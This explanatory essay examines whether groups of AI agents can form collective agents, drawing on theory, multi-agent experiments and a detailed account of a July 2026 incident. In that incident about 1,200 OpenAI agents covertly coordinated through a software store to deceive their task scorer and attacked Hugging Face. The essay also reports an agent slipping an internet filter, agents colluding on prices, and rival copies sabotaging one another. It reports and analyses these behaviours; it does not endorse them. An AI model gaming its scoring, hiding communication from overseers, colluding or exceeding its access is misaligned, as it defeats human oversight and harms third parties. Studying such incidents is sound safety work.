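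In September 2026, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, OpenAI paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company also abandoned its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But on 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it designed for long professional projects, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

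These pauses show that a developer can quickly withdraw permission from its models while they remain just as capable. They are weaker evidence that customers could do the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped their own training and tests, on computers they controlled. A firm that has dismissed the people who once did the work cannot go back to relying on them within two weeks. If it kept them, they may be out of practice, like Bainbridge's operators.

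### How the gap could close

Most of these series look gradual. The time horizon has grown exponentially without an obvious break, at least on tasks that a program can check. The longest Claude Code turns grew at a similar rate for three months and then fell back. Automatic approval rises steadily with a user's experience. But the change in the share of research that Claude "leads" looks abrupt, and so do the pauses, which a few managers could order in a day.

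Delegation can look gradual even if every firm switches abruptly. Suppose checking an agent's work costs 5 dollars a task and always catches mistakes. A firm that loses 500 dollars from each uncaught mistake saves money by dropping the check once the agent errs on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. A firm that loses 50,000 dollars saves money only once the rate falls below 0.01 per cent. As agents become more reliable, firms with different losses stop checking at different times, so the number that have stopped rises smoothly.

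By this reasoning, the gap between ability and sensible delegation is smaller than the headline horizons suggest. Few firms would leave an agent unchecked if it succeeded only 50 per cent of the time. If b is 1 in the curve above, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. This figure is rough because METR thinks it has too few tasks to measure such high success rates.

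The gap could still close quickly, even if no model improves, because permission is often a setting. If Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from asking to acting, many users could move to automatic approval on the same day. Anthropic could also train the agent to ask fewer questions. As agents get faster, waiting for a person to approve each step takes up more of the total time. A firm may then stop checking because its competitors have, before its own agents are reliable enough.

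## Can many AI systems and people together form a collective agent?

A firm that lets AI agents act without approval may run dozens of them at once, and they will interact with one another and with its staff. Each member of this group may pursue goals, but the group is a collective agent only if it, too, is best described as having goals and acting on them. Lawyers and journalists often describe companies and courts this way, and some philosophers think these descriptions are literally true.

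### Three judges and a contract

The best-known defence of that view is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They hold that an agent needs a picture of how the world is, preferences about how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group can have all three, but only if its members can combine their separate opinions into a consistent set. Voting on each question does not guarantee consistency, as an example adapted from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager shows. Three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, the builder owes damages if their contract was valid and he missed its deadline.

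| | Was the contract valid? | Did he miss the date? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. If every judge's answers to the first two questions were independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the majority verdicts of a three-judge court would conflict about 9 per cent of the time. The figure would approach 25 per cent as the court grew.

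List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give a group a complete and consistent set of views on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions, treats all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' votes on that question. The group has to give up at least one of these requirements. The court could vote on the first two questions and deduce the third, in which case the builder owes damages although two of the three judges think he does not. Or the judges could take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and revise one of their answers, which is a feedback loop at the level of the group.

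Counting the judges' views on damages is not enough to work out the court's view on damages. This answers the objection that talk of what a group thinks is only shorthand for what most of its members think. But a collective agent would also need to use its views to pursue goals, and the example does not show that the court has any, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule to the judges' votes.

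List extended the theory in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that companies and AI systems raise similar problems about who is responsible for what they do, because both are non-human and both can pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively suggested that an AI system, like a company, might under certain conditions be a responsible agent with limited rights. He thought regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else had accepted liability.

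One objection is that companies can respond to moral criticism only because they contain people who can. A director may feel ashamed or fear prison, and software that replaced the whole board would do neither. List could reply that what matters is whether the organisation changes course for good reasons, whether or not anyone in it feels shame or fear. The objection is a serious challenge to the idea that such a company could be morally responsible. It is a weaker challenge to the idea that the company could be an agent, because a company run entirely by software could still work to increase its market share.

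### Clever groups and groups with goals

Collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems, does not require a collective agent. At a livestock fair in 1906, nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight, even though the crowd had no goal as a group.

In 2010 Woolley and colleagues asked whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people seem to be. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading other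 people's emotions and took more equal turns in conversation.

Other researchers doubted that such a factor exists. Credé and Howardson re-analysed the evidence in 2017 and argued that it did not support one. In the same year, Bates and Gupta reported that members' individual intelligence explained most of their groups' performance. A team that included Woolley replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups, which defended the factor and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Either way, these scores measure how well groups perform tasks set by researchers, so they cannot show whether a group has a goal of its own.

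Adding AI to a group may not make it smarter either. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that groups benefit from members who think differently, and that people who write with language models tend to write more alike. Ten people using the same model may therefore produce much less varied contributions than they would by themselves.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony can build a mound although no single termite can, so building is an emergent capability of the colony. Similarly, three AI programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design a dangerous compound that none of them could design alone. Following Dennett, they ascribe a goal wherever doing so helps to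 predict behaviour. By this test the colony has the goal of building a mound, because assuming that goal helps to predict what the colony will do, though it predicts little about any single termite. They also imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each program only filters content or tries to keep users engaged. That shift could be a mere side effect, though, unless the programs found another way to produce it when somebody blocked the first.

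Systems can succeed together without that success being emergent, according to Hammond and colleagues. They describe an experiment by Jones and others in which an attacker split the job of writing insecure code between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model without such limits did the rest. Each model succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time alone, but the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues regard this as accumulation rather than emergence, and in any case the goal was the attacker's. They call discussion of emergence among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no example of collective agency among such agents. They were writing more than a year before July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents began exchanging messages during a test.

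### How agency might arise from simpler parts

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, propose ways a group could have more agency than its members. Their definition of agency follows Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but also requires a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. They regard this as autonomy over how to pursue an objective that comes from elsewhere.

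Miehling and colleagues draw their mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience. Agents with tools can act on the world and compare the results with what they expected. By reducing their prediction errors, they might learn what causes what. If they also tell one another how confident they are, the group might notice mistakes that no member would notice alone. Suppose one agent is 90 per cent sure that a file is out of date and another is 55 per cent sure that it is current. A group that shares these figures can check the file, while one that shares only the answers has a tie. Miehling and colleagues report no experiments of their own on these ideas, and they say that such abilities will not arise automatically.

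Their most direct argument about goals concerns delegation between agents. If one agent divides a task and gives part of it to another, the first sets the second's goal. The pair thus has some freedom over goals, although each agent has freedom only over means. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the person's original request constrains what happens at the end. For example, a manager might ask for more customers, and the fifth agent in the chain might be told to collect email addresses, with nothing to indicate that the manager cares about privacy.

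This explains well how a person can lose control over the details, but it explains collective agency less well. A single agent that makes a plan also sets itself intermediate goals, as Google's cooling system did when it chilled the water. One agent doing both jobs would have all the freedom that a separate planner and worker have together.

### Information that only the whole group carries

Claims that an AI team shows emergence are usually too informal for anyone to dispute, as Riedl and Rosas argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). The method they recommend divides up what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about an outcome Y:

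I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The quantity I is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Redundant information is available from either source, like the time of a train in two copies of a timetable. Unique information is available from only one source, and synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if two switches control the light on a staircase, you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both, so the switches provide one bit of synergistic information and no redundant or unique information.

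Most cases are mixed. In the builder's case, suppose there is a 50% chance that the contract is valid and an independent 50% chance that he missed the date. Learning either fact alone gives 0.31 bits about whether he owes damages, and learning both gives 0.81. A common convention treats the smaller of the two individual amounts as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. If we instead assume the facts share no information because they are independent, only 0.19 bits are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this difficulty, which arises because the theory provides three equations for four unknowns. No convention suits every purpose.

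For a group that changes over time, they recommend several tests. The simplest compares how well the state of the whole group predicts its own future with how well the members predict it separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum over members of I(Xₖ now; V next)

V describes the whole group, such as its total error, and Xₖ describes member k. A score above 0 is a sign of emergence, but a score below 0 does not rule it out, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every member that carries it. For example, if ten members behave identically and each carries the one bit needed to predict the group's next state perfectly, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

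### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these tests to a guessing game. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all reason alike do badly because they raise their guesses together, then lower them together. If their guesses are identical, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 283.

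Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first set contained only the rules. The second added a persona with an occupation, a personality and values, and the third also told agents to think about what the other agents might do. The personas affected the agents' reasoning. One agent cited experience of "corraling cattle" to explain why it should start near the middle.

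When the agents had personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than others. This division of roles was stronger when the agents also thought about one another. The current guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in this third condition, but they predicted it no better than the best pair among the three. Riedl concludes that the groups became stable mainly because their members aligned with the common feedback, not because of anything found only in larger combinations of agents.

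The evidence for emergence is statistically fragile. About 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the simplest test at the usual 5 per cent level, which is fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The evidence depends on results pooled over hundreds of groups and corrected for bias, which were above zero in all three conditions. The gain in performance is also uncertain, because the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, while neither alone predicted success. This fits the idea that a team needs both different roles and a shared aim, but it is a correlation from one artificial task.

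Even strong evidence of synergy would not establish agency, since two light switches can have it. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy. In his game, every agent's instructions stated the group's goal, so the groups coordinated towards a goal he had chosen. Reversing the feedback halfway through, so that "too high" meant "too low", would show whether a group could adapt, but Riedl would still have chosen the goal.

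Riedl and Rosas also apply their method to an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann of people working with an AI system. People improved even on questions that the system could not answer alone. The gain seems to have come from people learning to use the system, without comparable adaptation by the system. Riedl and Rosas would also count it as synergy if the system merely reminded someone of a fact she already knew. By that standard, a person and an old photograph that reminds her of a friend's name would form a synergistic system.

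Their proposal still improves on vague claims that a whole exceeds its parts, because it makes claims that evidence could refute. But somebody has to choose what counts as a part, which outcome matters and over what period, so emergence is frame-dependent too, as Abel and colleagues described for agency. There may also be some tension between emergence and agency. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile, since losing a single part can destroy it, while redundancy makes a system robust. A collective agent that kept pursuing its goal as members came and went would need a good deal of redundancy.

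### Who adapts to whom in a mixed group?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members paired off at random and wrote descriptions of the same ambiguous shape, made of geometric pieces. Each then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Members did not know whether their partners were people. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of all descriptions in the final round, and also measured how far people and agents had each moved towards the other side's original wording.

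| Share of AI agents | Agents and people | Final consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents strengthened the human consensus, apparently by adapting to it. A moderate share of agents disrupted it because neither side fully adopted the other's wording. When agents made up 75 per cent of a group, consensus returned, but around the agents' wording. Groups with few agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with many settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in the groups with many agents agreed less with the description they had helped to settle on.

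With eight agents in the group, people moved further than the agents did, even though a person's partner was an agent only about 35 per cent of the time and an agent's partner was a person about 70 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' common training, which made their descriptions alike from the start, and to their tendency to change their wording less from round to round. Two further experiments with eight agents support this explanation. When the researchers used a smaller model whose wording was less steady, consensus rose to 0.73, close to what groups led by people achieved. When they told the original agents to keep to their own wording, consensus fell, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

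The exact percentages are not reliable guides to other groups, because the 12.5 per cent condition had only three agents, the 75 per cent condition had only six people, and all the agents came from one family of models. But the results show that a group can appear to agree as strongly as before even when its members have changed whose ideas they agree on, which is important for anyone who uses consensus as a sign of what people want.

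None of these groups needed a goal of its own to behave this way. The game rewarded members for matching their partners, and 18 agents that start close together and change slowly are easy to match. Similarly, De Marzo and colleagues' agents followed the majority to a meaningless label. The preference for triangles over rabbits was emergent in the sense that nobody had planned it. Researchers could test whether the group would defend this preference by replacing half of the agents with people after round 40 and seeing whether the group got the newcomers to adopt it, although even that might be only a habit rather than a goal.

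### Swarms that search and build

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups with harder tasks. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, so the group found about three times as many flaws per token.

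However, about half of the group's discoveries were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* interprets the result similarly, though it expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination. Members of the group did build tools and specialise in different kinds of flaw without being assigned roles, which is good evidence of coordination, but their goal came from Anthropic's prompt.

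Groups found it much harder to build something together. Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to create an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents running on older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes to the shared code, then abandoned most of them. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so a swarm, like a company, seems to need more than an organisation chart to act as one agent.

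A group can make worse decisions than a single agent that has all the group's facts. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups running on the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. The agents either failed to mention what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.

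### Identical choices and price-fixing

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice without consulting one another, as cars that run the same software do. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another test, agents competing for time on a limited system all began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Their uniform behaviour defeated every agent's attempt to get time on the system, though an observer might mistake such uniformity for a plan.

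Price-fixing is a stronger candidate for collective agency. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market where each sold the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

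The agents with the private channel had an explicit agreement, unlike the traders in a flash crash. But each agent's goal of making as much profit as possible already explains why it would join a cartel. High prices would look like a goal of the cartel itself if its members accepted a lasting loss of profit to punish a member that undercut them or to recruit a new seller. Anthropic does not report such a test. It does mention a different game in which the agents talked and then all betrayed one another at the same time, so their willingness to act together depends on the situation.

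### A war over a programming language

In the experiment that came closest to group agency, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Yasseri and colleagues mention similar long-running conflicts between editing bots on Wikipedia, but the copies of the model were much more inventive. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

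How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to decide.

In several runs, agents running on Mythos 5 settled the dispute themselves by holding a contest over whose version of the program performed best. The losers then accepted the winner's language over what their users had asked for, so unlike the agents in the pricing game, they were no longer following their original instructions. Like List and Pettit's court, the three agents had adopted a procedure and acted on its decision even where it went against their individual aims.

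It was still a very weak kind of group agency. The agent working in Rust proposed a contest that it expected Rust to win, and worried about being caught choosing the measure to suit itself. Two people who toss a coin to settle an argument also bind themselves to a procedure, but they don't form a new agent by doing so. The case for calling the three agents a collective agent would be much stronger if they had taken later disputes to the same procedure and kept to its rulings after their users gave them new instructions, but the experiment lasted four hours and included only one dispute.

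## What did about 1,200 AI agents do when they began to communicate in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI organised themselves into a group over several days, although the company had meant to keep them apart. The group was far larger than any of Anthropic's swarms. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skills. Each agent had its own task and virtual computer, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's makers had not intended. Some agents that were stuck noticed traces of other agents in the store and began leaving notes.

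The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a message board on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents used the board to look for ways to deceive the program that scored their tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

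Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the group ended these runs, but they don't know what. By the end of 13 July, little activity remained.

The 1,200 agents were a small and unusual minority. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents took part, and most never found the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, though that set made up only 22 per cent of the test. The incident is therefore evidence of what agents did when they were stuck.

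### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could cover and could remove any information that was not already public. It withheld some figures and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used free computing worth about $400,000. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

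The investigators obtained more complete records with each visit. The first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, while the final set of about 1,300 contained a little over 90 per cent. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found Sol unreliable as an analyst. Its analysis often took the agents' point of view, and they worried that it exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

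This is a particular problem for claims about organisation, because the investigators didn't have time to read much of the AI's analysis of team structures. Their counts of messages and participants are more reliable than their explanations of what a team was trying to do. OpenAI's account cannot fully confirm those explanations, because it drew partly on the same investigation.

### A founder and a successor

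About ten hours after the first message, a new agent found the board and said it had the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The successor sent other agents hundreds of assignments, and those agents often passed part of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

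The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. While the successor was active, it sent only about 10 per cent of all assignments, and its share fell from near 20 per cent at first to about 5 per cent by 11 July. The share of agents whose work traced back to the successor could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent, because the sample was only 30. Other agents, not the successor, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and many participants specialised in one part of it.

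The group worked rather like a busy internet forum with a few energetic organisers. Of the messages that the investigators could classify, about half shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only 5 per cent were mainly about coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to wait.

### Rules for waiting and stopping

As the agents came to depend on the same files and machines, they adopted rules for using them. An agent could declare a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO a proposal. Some files had an owner, and only that agent could change them. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent on the team tested a spare copy, looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other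 agent and left the replacement in place.

In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a researcher about access to some data. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent was apparently the one that had found the login details for the attack on Hugging Face.

Some conventions took time to catch on. When the list of messages became too long to read easily, one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Roughly eight hours after that, a third agent saw a mailbox and copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, agents began to add digital signatures that proved who had written a message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys to check their signatures.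 Agents that later discovered the board also adopted the practice.

The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD. In a message that OpenAI quotes, an agent complained that another was blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". Agents also tried to predict when their virtual computers would restart. They saw patterns in a few cases, announced forecasts that proved wrong, and were unprepared for the largest waves of restarts.

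The agents' biggest failure was a false belief they shared. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But they had read about the test and believed the scoring would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this, so they could have submitted those answers and passed, and their days of organised work gained them nothing.

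### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently, and it never reported back. The others then warned against repeating it.

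One agent was less selfless. It proposed a new kind of experiment and inspired several others to try it. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task, decided the benefit was too small, and deleted its experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Many volunteers also thought they had little to lose, because they expected to fail the scoring anyway. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would remove that chance but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent gives up 0.05 expected passes, and the others gain two. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent values another's success at more than a fortieth of its own. A slight inclination to help others would be enough to explain this kind of sacrifice, even if the group had no goal of its own.

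### Was the group an agent?

Having a boundary is the condition of agency that the group met least well. Any agent that found the board could post on it, posters could not prove their identity until 13 July, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. The group came closer to meeting the condition of being the source of its own actions, since no person told the agents to cooperate or to attack another company. The group also adapted on 11 July, when hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours of learning that one of them had found a way into Hugging Face's systems. But each agent could have adapted this way on its own.

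It is harder to say whether the group had a goal. The investigators' AI examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it. If nearly every member had this aim, attributing it to the group as well adds little to our predictions. The agents that volunteered to sacrifice their own tasks are better evidence of a group goal, because an agent that wants only to pass its task should refuse to do this, while a group that wants information about the scoring can be expected to find a volunteer.

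Two other facts suggest that the group was a collective agent. Its work continued after some of its members were gone, as when the founder handed over its research, and some agents treated the group as an authority. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a person about what was happening, and none did. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

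However, List and Pettit's theory of group agency requires a way of combining members' opinions into consistent views, and the agents had only parts of one. A single veto could block a proposal, and a proposal could pass after 40 seconds of silence. But the agents had no procedure for settling what the group as a whole believed or wanted, so the group was at most a partial collective agent.

The sudden loss of the main coordinators might have tested whether the group was a collective agent, which should be able to replace them. A new coordinator emerged on 13 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had shrunk by then. The result is hard to interpret because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had found little of use. A clearer test would tell half the agents that they had already passed and let them keep running. If those agents kept working for the group, their own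 tasks could not be the reason.

### A hive, a tribe or a crowd

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a halt to AI development, compared an AI swarm to a colony of bees in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?*, saying that bees may be "better viewed as having one single mind". The comparison partly fits, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They often understood one another's messages immediately, even when these seemed too short to make sense. But worker bees rarely reproduce, so they have little to gain except through the hive, whereas each of OpenAI's agents had its own task to pass, and some put that task first.

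The psychologist Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, calls the group a tribe. He argues that members of a swarm only react to their neighbours, while a tribe has norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that keep it going. He sees all three in the July incident. The comparison to a tribe fits the vetoes, the volunteers and the handover better than the comparison to a bee colony does.

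Morris also claims that this behaviour emerged spontaneously and in the same steps as in human evolution, which is doubtful. The founder's handover and the volunteers' first experiments took place on the same day, 9 July, before mailboxes or signatures were widely used. Digital signatures and files with a single owner are ordinary tools of software engineering, and the agents probably knew of them from training. If so, they were borrowing human institutions rather than evolving new ones.

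A more modest explanation is that the agents were separate individuals with similar aims. They ran on much the same model, faced the same obstacle and read the same news, which is enough to explain why over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack. Imitation may also have played a part, since one agent that knew the attack was outside its task reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue."

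Separate aims explain the vetoes and sacrifices less well, because these also required the agents to be somewhat willing to help one another and follow common rules. "Tribe" is therefore the best of these descriptions, if it means a set of individuals with shared customs and not a single larger agent.

### Notes since May

Agents had been leaving notes for one another for two months before the July board filled up within hours. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 12 May needed a file that it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents using the software store as a message board, but decided not to stop the test. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, which erased the messages. On 8 July agents started leaving messages again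 by another method.

In this revival, agents with the same training faced the same kind of problem and found much the same solution. The founder of the main board started it to get help with its own task, and did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the period when an earlier board existed. These facts count against seeing the revival as a collective agent repairing itself.

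OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. It believes the behaviour began as a side effect of multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. One of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues something similar, but testing the idea was outside the scope of their investigation. Persistence could also explain the behaviour, since an agent that tries everything else may eventually try asking for help. OpenAI could test these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one with multi-agent tasks and one without, and giving both the same impossible problems.

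A gradual change in the agents' habits could still have produced a sudden change in the group. As with the flattering chatbot, growth depends on a multiplier. Here it is the average number of new notes each note prompts, and a small rise from below 1 to above 1 is enough to start growth. Nobody has measured this number for the July agents, and the board did not grow as a simple chain reaction would. It had 53 members after three hours but only 76 after six. Many of the later members arrived because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the group's size depended partly on the company's schedule.

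People noticed the group long after it formed. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate through a shared message board.
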